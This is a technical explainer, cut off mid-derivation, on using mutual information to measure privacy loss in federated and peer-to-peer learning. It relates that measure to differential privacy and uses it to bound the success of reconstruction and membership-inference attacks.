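# Mutual Information as a Measure of Privacy Loss in Distributed Learning

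## What does mutual information measure when it is used for privacy?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several parties hold and do not want to pool. Each party computes on its own data and sends out only the results. In a Swedish pilot project, two healthcare providers used it to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection concluded that the model weights the providers exchanged might contain sensitive information, which an attacker could potentially extract, and the project got no extension (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025, *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*).

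Such a decision requires a measure of how much information the messages contain. One candidate is mutual information, a quantity from information theory that measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For privacy, it measures how much seeing the messages reduces the adversary's uncertainty about a participant's data.

### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers, its weights w. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the model's error on the data. It usually does this using the gradient, which lists the rate at which the error changes with each weight. Participant i computes its gradient g_i from its own data.

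In server-based learning every participant deals with one central server. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization*, describe a round t as follows. The n participants start from the current weights w(t). Each computes its gradient at those weights and sends it to the server. The server averages the gradients, and the model takes a small step against the average:

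w(t+1) = w(t) − (μ/n) · [g_1(t) + g_2(t) + … + g_n(t)]

Here μ is the step size. The rounds repeat until the model stops improving. Participants often take several steps locally, then send the total change in their weights instead of a single gradient.

Peer-to-peer learning has no server. The participants are nodes in a network, and each exchanges messages only with its neighbours. In the simplest version node i keeps its own copy of the model, collects the gradients of its d_i neighbours, and updates the copy:

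w_i(t+1) = w_i(t) − (μ/d_i) · [sum of g_j(t) over the neighbours j of i]

Repeated exchanges between neighbours spread information through the network. Another family of peer-to-peer methods treats agreement between neighbours as a constraint in an optimisation problem. Its nodes exchange auxiliary variables instead of gradients.

Gradients can reveal the data they were computed from, although people long believed they were safe to share. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) used gradient inversion to recover training images accurately to the pixel and texts to the token. This attack starts from a guess at the data, computes the gradient the guess would produce, and adjusts the guess until that gradient matches the observed one.

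Membership inference is a narrower attack, in which the attacker already holds a record, such as one patient's file, and wants to know whether it was in the training data. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) explains that gradients help the attacker because a model produces only a small gradient on a record it has already fitted, and typically a larger one on a record it has not seen.

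Attacks are an unreliable measure of privacy, though. Valadi and colleagues found that a server that follows the protocol would probably fail to reconstruct images from the gradients of modern, performance-optimised vision models, even when a gradient comes from a single image. They excluded attackers who have a generative model trained on similar data. Such a failure can mean that the gradient lacks the information, or only that the attack's search got stuck and a better one would succeed. Mutual information is a property of the messages and the data, so it does not depend on how well an attacker searches.

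### The adversary and its view

The passive adversary is a group of corrupt nodes that follow the protocol but pool everything they see to infer the honest nodes' data. The eavesdropper controls no node and reads every message sent over an unencrypted channel. Encryption would prevent this, but Li, Gundersen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Processing* that it adds a lot of overhead to iterative algorithms, which use the same channels repeatedly.

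In *When Is Distributed Nonlinear Aggregation Private?*, Yu, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) let the two adversaries work together. Their combined view, O, contains the inputs and outputs of the corrupt nodes, every random number those nodes drew, and all messages between any two parties, over the whole run rather than just one round. Covering the whole run matters in practice because, according to *United We Defend* (2026), membership attacks that follow a record's statistics through training do better than attacks based on the updates alone.

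Both of these adversaries are passive, meaning that they don't tamper with anything. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a server that sends out weights specially crafted to make the returned gradients easy to invert. A bound proved for a passive adversary does not cover that server.

### Entropy, mutual information and two rules

Information theory treats the private data as a random variable X. The adversary does not know its value but knows, or assumes, how likely each value is. The entropy

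H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

measures this uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, a number drawn evenly from 256 possibilities has 8 bits, and a constant has none. After the adversary sees O, an average uncertainty H(X|O) remains, the conditional entropy. Mutual information is the drop:

I(X; O) = H(X) − H(X|O)

The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Information measures* prove the basic properties of mutual information. It is symmetric and never negative, and it is zero exactly when X and O are independent. Re-encoding either variable by a one-to-one map does not change the mutual information.

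Suppose two participants each hold the result of a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and the adversary sees only the sum. Half the time the sum is 0 or 2, which reveals both flips. The other half it is 1, and the first participant's flip is as uncertain as before. The adversary's uncertainty about that flip therefore falls from one bit to an average of half a bit, so I(X; O) = 0.5 bit. This value is an average over outcomes, and in any single outcome the participant loses either the whole bit or nothing.

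Conditional mutual information is the same drop for an adversary who already knows some third thing Z:

I(X; Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y, Z)

Conditional mutual information can be larger than unconditional mutual information. Let X be a secret bit and Z a random key bit, and let the message Y be 0 if X and Z are equal and 1 if they differ. Without the key, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so I(X; Y) = 0. Someone who holds the key can work out the secret from the message, so I(X; Y|Z) = 1 bit.

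Most derivations of privacy bounds rest on two rules. The chain rule splits the information in a pair of observations:

I(X; Y, Z) = I(X; Y) + I(X; Z|Y)

Observing Y reduces the uncertainty about X from H(X) to H(X|Y), and then observing Z reduces it to H(X|Y, Z). The total privacy loss is the sum of the two reductions. Since neither reduction can be negative, adding something to the adversary's view can never lower the loss.

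The data processing inequality concerns a chain X → Y → Z, in which Z depends on X only through Y. It states that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

If X is the data, Y is the messages an attacker sees, and Z is computed from Y, then the chain rule expands I(X; Y, Z) in two ways. It equals I(X; Y), because Z adds nothing about X once Y is known, and it also equals I(X; Z) plus a non-negative term. I(X; Z) therefore cannot exceed I(X; Y), which means that no computation on the messages creates information about the data. An attacker's reconstruction is such a computation, so it can contain no more information about X than the messages did.

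Li and colleagues use the inequality to analyze long protocols. They consider nodes that compute the average of their private numbers, where each node hides its number with noise once, at the start. Everything the nodes exchange afterwards is a function of those noisy starting values, so a bound on the leak in the starting values also covers the hundreds of later messages.

### The privacy loss

The privacy loss of an honest participant i is I(X_i; O), the mutual information between its private data X_i and the adversary's view O. Yu and colleagues use this definition for both server-based and peer-to-peer learning. When I(X_i; O) is zero, seeing O does not change the probability the adversary assigns to any value of X_i, however much computing power the adversary has.

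The idea goes back to Claude Shannon, who in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) called a cipher perfectly secret if intercepting the ciphertext does not change the probabilities of the possible messages. In present notation, this is I(message; ciphertext) = 0. The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie (2015) traces both this paper and the 1948 paper that founded information theory to a classified report on cryptography that Shannon wrote in 1945.

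Shannon also measured imperfect secrecy by the entropy that remains after interception. In one example, every letter of a message is shifted along the alphabet by the same unknown distance. Before interception, the shift is one of 26 equally likely values, an uncertainty of 4.7 bits. As the interceptor collects the first five letters, the uncertainty falls to about 4.1, 3.2, 2.0, 0.9 and 0 bits. These figures are for one text, whereas mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty averaged over all texts.

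A cipher should reveal nothing to anyone without the key, but in joint training the corrupt nodes are entitled to the finished model, which depends on everyone's data. For cases where the participants must learn the result, *LoByITFL* (2024), which proposes a secure training protocol, uses a conditional measure. It requires I(X; Y|Z) = 0, where Z is the result of the computation, so that an observation Y adds nothing about the data X beyond what the result reveals. The unconditional I(X_i; O) is usually above zero even if nothing else leaks, because the view O includes the result.

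### Hiding a number behind Gaussian noise

Suppose a participant holds a single number S and adds random noise R before sending it, so that the adversary sees Z = S + R. Let S and R be independent and Gaussian (bell-shaped), with variances σ_S² and σ_R². For continuous variables the differential entropy h, which replaces the sum in the definition of H by an integral over the probability density, does the work of H. For a Gaussian variable of variance σ² it equals ½ log₂(2πeσ²). To someone who knows S, the only uncertainty left in Z is the noise. Hence

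I(S; Z) = h(Z) − h(Z|S) = h(Z) − h(R) = ½ log₂(1 + σ_S²/σ_R²)

With noise as strong as the data the leak is half a bit. Solving for the noise gives σ_R² = σ_S²/(2^(2ε) − 1) for a leak of ε bits:

| Leak in bits | Noise variance, relative to the data's variance | Noise standard deviation, relative to the data's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.067 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 2.6 |
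| 0.01 | 72 | 8.5 |

For small leaks, the noise variance needed is roughly inversely proportional to the leak, so cutting the leak to a tenth takes about ten times the variance. If nothing cancels the noise later, it ends up in the trained model.

Li and colleagues' proof also shows that the formula is an upper limit on the leak when the noise is Gaussian and the data is not, because the Gaussian has the largest differential entropy of all distributions with a given variance. A designer who knows only the variance of the data can therefore still use the formula safely.

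The formula also gives the total leak from repeated messages. Suppose the participant sends the same number twice, each time adding fresh noise with the same variance as the data. The adversary can average the two messages, which halves the noise variance, so the total leak is ½ log₂ 3, or about 0.79 bit. By the chain rule, this is 0.5 bit from the first message plus about 0.29 bit from the second, given the first. Ten such messages leak about 1.7 bits. Adding up their individual leaks would give 5 bits, which is a valid but loose upper limit here, and counting only one message would understate the loss by more than a factor of three.

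### Why continuous data gives infinite values

As the noise approaches zero, the Gaussian formula grows without limit. More generally, MIT OpenCourseWare proves that I(X; X) equals H(X) when X is discrete and is infinite when X is continuous. Writing a real number exactly takes infinitely many binary digits, and a noiseless copy reveals all of them. Mutual information takes the same values for any message from which the adversary can compute X exactly.

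Gradients can be messages of this kind. Diana and colleagues describe a known case, a network whose first layer connects every input to every neuron. Suppose the gradient comes from one record x, and x activates a neuron in that layer. The gradient with respect to the neuron's input weights is some number c times x, and the gradient with respect to its bias (a constant the neuron adds to its input) is c. Unless c is zero, dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives x, without any search. If the entries of x are continuous, the privacy loss is infinite.

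The loss can be infinite even when the records cannot be fully recovered. When the gradient comes from a batch of records, the same division returns a weighted average of them. This average may not determine any one record, but it is a noiseless continuous function of the participant's data. By the data processing inequality, I(X_i; f(X_i)) is at least I(f(X_i); f(X_i)), which is infinite. The loss is therefore infinite both for a participant who publishes every record and for one who publishes only the exact mean of a thousand, and the difference between the two losses is undefined.

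Some papers wrongly give differential entropy as the upper limit on mutual information. Yu, Gundersen and colleagues write that the adversary can fully infer the private data when I(X_i; O) = h(X_i). But a number distributed uniformly between 0 and 1 has a differential entropy of 0, so by this criterion a loss of zero would count as full recovery, even though the adversary has learned nothing. If the number is distributed uniformly between 0 and ½, h is −1 bit, which mutual information cannot equal because it is never negative. Converting the data from metres to centimetres also raises the differential entropy by 6.6 bits, but does not change how much information a message carries about the data.

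For a Gaussian variable with variance 1, the differential entropy h is about 2.05 bits. An adversary who has learned 2.05 bits through Gaussian noise still has a typical error of 0.24 standard deviations, so the estimate is good but far from exact. Exact knowledge corresponds to a conditional differential entropy of minus infinity, not zero. Treating zero as exact knowledge is an error of interpretation and does not affect the paper's lower bounds, which compare one mutual information with another.

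There are two ways to get finite values. The first is to treat the data as discrete, since Li and colleagues note that data in a computer already is. Mutual information is then at most the entropy H(X_i), and it reaches this limit when X_i can be fully recovered. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with 8 bits for each of three colour values, the limit is at most 24,576 bits. Each additional binary digit of precision raises the limit by up to one bit per number.

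The second is noise. Once a message contains noise with a smooth distribution, as in the Gaussian example, the loss settles at a finite value, and storing the data more precisely hardly changes it. The noise does not have to be added deliberately, because other honest participants' data has the same effect when the adversary sees only a sum. Secure aggregation relies on this effect by letting a receiver learn the sum of the updates and nothing more about the individual ones.

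### What the number depends on

A privacy loss in bits is only as meaningful as the data distribution used to compute it. *Topology-Dependent Privacy Bound For Decentralized Federated Learning* (2023) estimates by simulation how much the sum over a group of honest nodes leaks about one member, first for Gaussian data and then for data distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. For a group of two, the leak has a closed form and equals 0.5 bit for Gaussian data and 0.72 bit for uniform data. The protocol and the view are the same in both cases, so the 44 percent difference comes from the assumption about the data.

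Nobody knows the distribution of real data. If an analyst treats every pattern of pixels as equally likely, an image has the full 24,576 bits of entropy given above, and an attack that recovers it is counted as leaking thousands of bits that anyone could have guessed because neighbouring pixels look alike. Participants' data can also be dependent. Two hospitals in the same town have similar patients, so a corrupt hospital knows something about the honest one's data before the first message. Li and colleagues assume independence in their worked examples.

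One response is to stop relying on a single distribution. *Information-Theoretic Bounds on the Generalization Error and Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning* (2020) gives two definitions, both of which measure the information about one record, given all the others. The paper computes this under one fixed distribution. The alternative, which it credits to Cuff and Yu, takes the largest value over all distributions, bringing the measure close to differential privacy, the standard worst-case guarantee. Treating a single record as the secret also changes what the number means. A loss of 10 bits about a dataset of a thousand patients could be a hundredth of a bit about each patient, or 10 bits about one.

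Mutual information also depends on what the analyst counts as part of the adversary's view. *Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning* (2024) compares several settings with one adversary node. With a server and no further protection, that node obtains every participant's gradient. In a peer-to-peer network it obtains only its neighbours' gradients, and with secure aggregation it obtains only a weighted sum of them. If there is also an eavesdropper on unencrypted channels, the unprotected peer-to-peer view includes every gradient and loses its advantage over the server.

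The same paper measures information about the gradient G_i instead of the data X_i. In a single round with fixed starting weights, this never understates the information revealed about the data, because the view O depends on the data only through the gradient and the data processing inequality gives I(X_i; O) ≤ I(G_i; O). The paper then averages the loss over all honest nodes. In a large network, this average can be low even if the corrupt node learns the full gradients of its few neighbours.

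## How does a bound in bits relate to differential privacy?

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change the output of a randomised procedure. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006 for databases that answer statistical queries. Unlike I(X_i; O), it does not require a probability distribution for the data. Some papers on distributed learning justify using mutual information by its link to differential privacy, but that link concerns a different quantity from I(X_i; O).

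### The two standard definitions

Take a database x = (x_1, …, x_n) with one record per person, and a procedure that produces a random output O with probabilities that depend on x. Two databases are neighbours if they differ in exactly one record. The procedure satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for all neighbours x and x′ and every set A of possible outputs,

P(O in A | x) ≤ e^ε · P(O in A | x′)

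The factor e^ε is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1 and 2.7 for ε = 1. If an adversary knows every record but one, seeing the output can change their odds between two candidate values for that record by at most this factor.

Suppose a person answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability ¾ and falsely with probability ¼. Either answer is at most three times as likely under one truth as under the other, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

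The relaxed form, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small constant:

P(O in A | x) ≤ e^ε · P(O in A | x′) + δ

The constant δ allows for outputs that one database can produce and its neighbour cannot. When ε is zero, δ is the most that one record can change the probability of any event. In the survey example, this is ½.

*Information-Theoretic Approaches to Differential Privacy* (Ünsal and Önen, 2022) describes the usual ways to meet these definitions. The designer first finds the sensitivity s, the most that changing one record can change the exact answer. Adding noise from a Laplace distribution (a two-sided exponential) with scale s/ε gives ε-differential privacy. Adding Gaussian noise with variance 2s² ln(1.25/δ)/ε² gives the (ε, δ) form when both parameters are below 1.

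### Cuff and Yu's definition

Cuff and Yu (2016), in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*, point out an assumption hidden in the comparison of neighbours. It protects a record against an adversary who already knows all the others. They make this explicit by conditioning on X_−i, the records of everyone except person i. A procedure has mutual-information differential privacy at level m if

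I(X_i; O | X_−i) ≤ m nats

for every person i and every joint distribution of the n records. A nat, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, equals 1.44 bits. Because the bound must hold for every distribution, m describes the procedure alone, much as the capacity of a communication channel describes the channel. In the survey example the worst distribution makes both truths equally likely, and the loss is 0.19 bit, or 0.13 nats.

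Their theorem places this definition between the other two:

ε-differential privacy ⪰ mutual-information differential privacy ⪰ (ε, δ)-differential privacy

The sign ⪰ means "at least as strong as", in the sense that for every positive level of the weaker guarantee, however strict, some positive level of the stronger one ensures it. Also under the theorem, mutual-information differential privacy and (ε, δ)-differential privacy are equivalent if either the number of values a record can take or the number of possible outputs is bounded. Pure ε-differential privacy is strictly stronger even then.

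The proof of the first relation uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of the logarithm of the ratio between two probability distributions. Under ε-differential privacy, this logarithm never exceeds ε for neighbouring databases, so the divergence is at most ε. Cuff and Yu tighten this limit to the smaller of ε and ε². The conditional mutual information I(X_i; O | X_−i) is the average divergence between the distribution of O given all the records and its distribution given all but X_i. The second distribution is a mixture of the output distributions of neighbouring databases. The divergence from a mixture is at most the average divergence from its components, so the conditional mutual information has the same limit.

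The second relation follows from considering any two neighbouring databases and any event A. The bound m holds for every distribution, so it holds when the database is certain to be one of these two. All the other records are then constant, and m limits how well the two databases can be told apart by whether A occurs. This gives (0, √(2m))-differential privacy.

The way back from (ε, δ) to mutual information needs the finiteness condition. Cuff and Yu first reduce ε to zero at the price of a larger δ. They then use the fact that two similar distributions over finitely many values have similar entropies. This gives a limit of

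2h(δ) + 2δ ln K nats

where h(δ) is the entropy, in nats, of an event with probability δ. K is the number of possible outputs or one more than the largest number of values a record can take, whichever is smaller.

A simple procedure shows why K matters. It publishes a record with probability δ and otherwise publishes nothing, which satisfies (0, δ)-differential privacy however large the record is. If the record has N equally likely values, the loss is δ log₂ N bits, which grows without limit as N increases. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has up to 24,576 bits of entropy, so δ = 0.001 allows a loss of up to 24.6 bits. The equivalence still holds for such records, but a small δ no longer guarantees a small loss in bits.

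### Equivalent guarantees with different parameters

Equivalence here means only that the parameters can go to zero together, not that their values are interchangeable. The survey procedure has ε = 1.1 by the first definition, δ = 0.5 by the second with ε set to zero, and a loss of 0.19 bit by Cuff and Yu's.

Converting a bound in bits to δ gives a much weaker guarantee because δ scales with the square root of the bound. At ε = 0, a bound of 0.01 bit guarantees δ = 0.12, and a bound of 0.0001 bit guarantees δ = 0.012. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses δ = 1/1200 in one experiment. Guaranteeing that value at ε = 0 through this conversion would require a bound of about half a millionth of a bit. A positive ε permits a smaller δ, but Cuff and Yu note that δ cannot fall below a positive threshold that depends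 on m.

The definitions also treat groups of records differently. If a procedure is ε-differentially private for one record, it is kε-differentially private for k records. Cuff and Yu show that their own definition lacks this property. In their example, a procedure holds two real numbers and usually outputs nothing informative, but with a small probability p it reveals whether they are equal and, if so, their common value. Someone who knows one number learns at most p bits about the other. Someone who knows neither may see the common value exactly, so the loss about the pair is infinite when the numbers are equal and drawn from a continuous distribution.

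This matters in distributed learning because a participant's private data X_i is usually a whole dataset. If the participant is a hospital, for example, a bound on the information about each patient's record, given the others, does not by itself bound the information about the hospital's whole dataset.

### What the loss in distributed learning leaves out

Ünsal and Önen name conditioning on all other records and maximizing over distributions as two major strengths of Cuff and Yu's definition. The loss I(X_i; O) does neither. One reason Yu and colleagues give for choosing this loss is that mutual information is "intrinsically linked" to ε-differential privacy, for which they cite Cuff and Yu. But Cuff and Yu contrast their definition with earlier work that used unconditional mutual information, and their equivalence does not apply to that measure.

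A sum shows how far apart the two quantities can be. Let N participants each hold an independent Gaussian number with the same variance, and let the adversary see only the exact sum. For participant i, the other N − 1 numbers act as noise with N − 1 times the variance of X_i. The Gaussian formula gives

I(X_i; sum) = ½ log₂(1 + 1/(N − 1)) = ½ log₂(N/(N − 1))

The unconditional loss, I(X_i; sum), is 0.5 bit for two participants, 0.076 bit for ten and 0.0072 bit for a hundred, and it goes to zero as the group grows. But an adversary who knows the other N − 1 numbers can subtract them from the sum and obtain X_i exactly. Since X_i is continuous, I(X_i; sum | X_−i) is infinite for every N, so the procedure does not satisfy mutual-information differential privacy at any finite level.

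Restoring the maximum over distributions would also expose the problem, even without conditioning. As the variance of the other participants' numbers approaches zero, they hide less of X_i, and I(X_i; sum) grows without limit. More generally, conditioning on X_−i averages the loss over cases in which the other records are fixed. Each case is also an unconditional loss under a distribution that makes those records constant, so the maximum unconditional loss over all distributions is at least as large as Cuff and Yu's value.

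The adversary's view O includes the corrupt nodes' data, which brings back part of the conditioning. Li and colleagues analyze the extreme case, with one honest node, n − 1 corrupt nodes and independent data. The loss then equals the information in the corrupt nodes' outputs given everyone else's data, as in Cuff and Yu's definition, but it still depends on one assumed distribution. With fewer corrupt nodes, the honest participants' data remains unknown to the adversary and still acts as noise.

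### Independent and correlated data

Whether conditioning raises or lowers the loss depends on how the records relate to each other. The chain rule expands the information in O and X_−i together in two ways:

I(X_i; O, X_−i) = I(X_i; X_−i) + I(X_i; O | X_−i)

I(X_i; O, X_−i) = I(X_i; O) + I(X_i; X_−i | O)

Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives

I(X_i; O | X_−i) − I(X_i; O) = I(X_i; X_−i | O) − I(X_i; X_−i)

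If the records are independent, the last term is zero. The term before it cannot be negative, so conditioning cannot lower the loss. For independent data, a bound on Cuff and Yu's quantity therefore also bounds I(X_i; O).

The earlier example of two fair coin flips with a published sum fits this equation. The unconditional loss is 0.5 bit and the conditional loss is 1 bit. The losses differ because knowing the sum makes the independent flips dependent. For example, if the sum is 1, each flip determines the other.

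When data are correlated, the unconditional loss can exceed the conditional loss. Cuff and Yu consider n people who all hold the same bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a curator who publishes the average with Laplace noise of scale 1/(nε). This satisfies ε-differential privacy. With n = 1000 and ε = 0.1, the scale is 0.01, while the true average is either 0 or 1. An adversary who guesses the nearer of the two is wrong with probability about 10⁻²², so the unconditional loss I(X_i; O) is almost exactly 1 bit, which is the whole record. The conditional loss is zero, since anyone who knows another person's bit already knows this one.

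Correlations in real data are weaker, but the genomes of family members or the records of patients at neighbouring hospitals raise the same problem. Differential privacy limits what a person's own record adds to the output, but not what the output reveals about that person through other people's records.

### Definitions in between

In *Information-Theoretic Bounds on the Generalization Error and Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning*, Yagli, Dytso and Poor call their fixed-distribution measure Bayesian mutual-information privacy. The measure keeps the conditioning, and they choose it because it is easier to compute than ε-differential privacy.

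One restatement of Cuff and Yu's definition takes the maximum only over distributions in which the records are independent and identically distributed, which makes it weaker than the original. For example, a procedure might take a thousand binary records and publish the first one only if all the others are 0. If the records are identically distributed, the others are all 0 with reasonable probability only when 1s are rare, and then the first record has little entropy. The loss therefore never exceeds about 0.004 bit. Cuff and Yu's maximum also covers the case in which the first record is a fair coin flip and the others are certain to be 0, where the loss is 1 bit.

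For several users, Yagli and colleagues define a per-user form. It measures the information that the final model contains about one record of a user, given that user's other records. The records of the other users are not part of the condition. Suppose ten users hold a hundred independent Gaussian numbers each, all with the same variance, and the final model is the average of all thousand. The information about one number is then:

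- 0.00072 bit for an adversary who knows none of the other numbers
- 0.00080 bit given the same user's other 99 numbers, the per-user form
- infinite given all 999 other numbers

The per-user value is finite because the other nine users' data acts as noise. But if those nine users were corrupt nodes, they could subtract their own data to find the tenth user's average. The calculation also counts only the final model as output. A server that receives each user's exact average separately can recover a record if it knows the user's other records, so the loss is infinite again.

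Wu (2019), in *Constructing Privacy Channels from Information Channels*, keeps the maximum but drops the conditioning, measuring privacy loss as the largest I(X_i; O) over all individuals and a permitted set of distributions. If every distribution were permitted, including the one in which everybody holds the same bit, a small bound would prevent the output from distinguishing a population of all 0s from one of all 1s, which would make most statistics useless. Wu therefore permits only distributions with at least a certain total entropy, assuming that no adversary knows almost everything about a large dataset. It is hard to evaluate how much this assumption lowers the calculated loss for a given procedure, and Wu leaves this as an open problem.

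Cuff and Yu also describe a form that bounds I(X_i; O | X_S) for every subset S of the other records, under a given distribution. It covers adversaries who know none, some, or all of the other records. This form suits distributed learning better than assuming either none or all, since any coalition of corrupt nodes corresponds to such a subset. *Predictability as a Fine-Grained Measure for Privacy* (2026) still conditions on all other records to measure how much an output helps to predict a yes-or-no property of one record.

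| Measure | What the adversary knows besides the messages or output | Distribution of the data | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuff and Yu | all other records | worst case | maximum |
| Yagli and colleagues, general form | all other records | fixed | maximum |
| Yagli and colleagues, per-user form | the same user's other records | fixed | maximum over one user's records |
| Wu | nothing | worst case within a permitted set | maximum |
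| Elkordy and colleagues | nothing, or what colluding users know | fixed | maximum over users |
| Yu and colleagues | the corrupt nodes' data | fixed | each honest node separately |
| *Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning* | its own gradient | fixed | average over honest nodes |

### The case for an average measure

Li and colleagues prefer an average measure partly because the worst case can be far from what a typical user loses. Elkordy and colleagues make a similar argument about summed updates, noting that some combinations rule out any finite ε but are, in their view, unlikely in real training.

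Feasibility is another reason. Noise for differential privacy is usually calibrated to the sensitivity, and Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025), in *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier*, note that computing the sensitivity is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known that works for every procedure. An average loss can be bounded by simulation instead. In PAC privacy, the framework they build on, the designer runs the procedure on many datasets drawn from an assumed distribution and estimates the covariance matrix Σ of the outputs. Adding Gaussian noise with covariance Σ_B then keeps the loss below

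½ log₂ det(I + Σ Σ_B⁻¹)

where I is the identity matrix. This is the Gaussian formula in several dimensions. Zhang and Vorobeychik prove that the bound is exact only when the noisy output is itself Gaussian. Otherwise the method adds more noise than the target requires.

A third argument for mutual information is that it can account for correlated data. With a realistic joint distribution, I(X_i; O) includes what the output reveals about a person through other people's records, which differential privacy leaves out. This advantage disappears when the analysis assumes that people's records are independent, as Elkordy and colleagues do in their theorem.

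### The case for a worst-case measure

The main argument for a worst-case measure is that it does not require trusting an assumed distribution. *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (2024) adds that such a guarantee also protects people in unlikely situations. An average gives little weight to people with unusual data. Suppose one person in a thousand has a disease, and a procedure publishes a patient's status without any noise. The average loss is only 0.011 bit, because most patients' status was already nearly certain, yet the patient with the disease is fully exposed. A maximum over distributions includes the case in which both statuses are equally likely, so it gives a loss of one full bit.

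PAC privacy has a related weakness. It adds little noise in directions where the simulated outputs hardly vary, so a participant whose data moves the output in one of those directions gets little protection.

Even when maximized over distributions, mutual information is still an average of ln[P(o | x_i)/P(o)] over records and outputs. Wu shows that ε-differential privacy instead limits the largest value of this logarithm, for all distributions with independent records. *Minimax Quantile Lower Bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making with Privacy* (2026) accordingly treats a limit on mutual information as weaker than differential privacy, but natural for theoretical analysis.

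An average such as mutual information can also be a poor guide to the worst case when data is correlated. *The Hidden Cost of Correlation* (2025) studies local differential privacy, in which people randomise their data before sending it. Even then, one attribute can leak information about another that is correlated with it. Among pairs of attributes with a normalised mutual information of 0.5, the worst-case leakage varied by about 0.6 when the mechanism's ε was 1.

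An experiment by Elkordy and colleagues shows how much the choice of measure can matter. They trained a linear model on handwritten digits with 1,000 users and added Gaussian noise to the summed updates. The estimated privacy loss was 0.046 percent of the data's entropy with noise labelled ε = 5000 and 0.034 percent with the much stronger noise labelled ε = 5. The model was more than 90 percent accurate at ε = 5000 but less than 50 percent accurate at ε = 10. These ε values are nominal, because the noise formula is proved only for ε below 1. By the average measure, the weak noise was almost as private as the strong noise and far more useful, but its nominal worst-case guarantee, a factor of e^5000, is worthless.

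## What does a number of bits say about an attack?

An attack is a computation on the adversary's view, so a bound on I(X_i; O) limits every attack, including ones nobody has thought of yet. How restrictive the limit is depends on what the attacker wants to learn. One bit can fully reveal a yes-or-no secret but is almost no help in reconstructing a whole image.

### From bits to a success rate

Xiao and Devadas (2022), in *PAC Privacy*, give a conversion for any attack that either succeeds or fails, such as naming the right patient or landing within some distance of the true value. Let s₀ be the best success rate possible without the view O, and s the success rate with it. If s is above s₀, then

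s log₂(s/s₀) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − s₀)) ≤ I(X_i; O)

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no events with probabilities s and s₀. It grows as s rises above s₀, so a limit on the right side caps s.

The proof compares two situations. In one, the adversary gets the view O that X_i produced. In the other, it gets a view from an unrelated run, so its success rate is at most s₀. The mutual information I(X_i; O) is the divergence between the distributions of the pair (X_i, O) in these two situations. Whether the attack succeeds is computed from the pair, and no computation can increase a divergence. If the adversary already knows something about X_i, the same inequality holds with the conditional mutual information on the right and a higher s₀ that accounts for this knowledge.

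Suppose X_i is one of M equally likely values. A blind guess succeeds with s₀ = 1/M, and the inequality becomes Fano's inequality, the standard limit on guessing in information theory. It has a simpler, slightly weaker form:

s ≤ (I(X_i; O) + 1)/log₂ M

The extra 1 is there because a yes-or-no event has at most one bit of entropy. For M = 2²⁰, about a million values, a blind guess is right about once in a million tries. After a leak of one bit, the simple form caps the success rate at 10 percent, and the full inequality caps it at 6.8 percent. *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) applies Fano's inequality this way to data reconstruction, where the secret is a training record and the observation is the trained model.

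An adversary's true chance of success is often far below the limit set by Fano's inequality. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) gives the example of a program that publishes the last 5 bits of a random 32-bit number. Fano's inequality puts the adversary's chance of guessing the whole number at no more than 19 percent. But the adversary must still guess the other 27 bits, so its actual chance is one in 134 million.

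### Yes-or-no secrets

In the balanced version of membership inference, a fair coin decides whether a record enters the training set. The usual score is the attacker's advantage, which *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) defines as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. With a fair coin, the advantage equals 2s − 1, where s is the probability that the attacker guesses correctly, so an attacker who is right 75 percent of the time has an advantage of 0.5.

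Here s₀ = ½. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the difference between two probabilities by the square root of a divergence, gives s − ½ ≤ √(I/2), with I in nats. Doubling both sides gives

advantage ≤ √(2I)

or about 1.18·√I with I in bits. The limit is close to what real mechanisms reach. The survey answer that is truthful with probability ¾ leaks 0.19 bit and gives an advantage of 0.5, where the formula allows 0.51.

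Small leaks matter more than they seem to because of the square root, as in the conversion from bits to δ. To lower the limit to 0.01, the leak must be reduced to about 0.00007 bit.

In this formula, I is the information about the membership bit alone. By the data processing inequality, it is at most the information leaked about the whole dataset, so that larger quantity can be used in its place. But once the larger quantity reaches one bit, the formula no longer limits the advantage. Averaging over records can give a useful limit. Suppose a hospital picks its training records from a thousand candidates by independent coin flips, and the view leaks 10 bits about the selection. The leak per candidate then averages at most 0.01 bit, so the average advantage is at most 0.12.

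### Reconstruction error

When the secret is a number, closeness matters more than an exact hit. Let X_i be Gaussian with variance σ², and let D be the mean squared error of an estimate computed from O. Once the adversary has seen O, its uncertainty about X_i is the same as its uncertainty about the error of its estimate. An error with mean square D has a differential entropy of at most ½ log₂(2πeD), so

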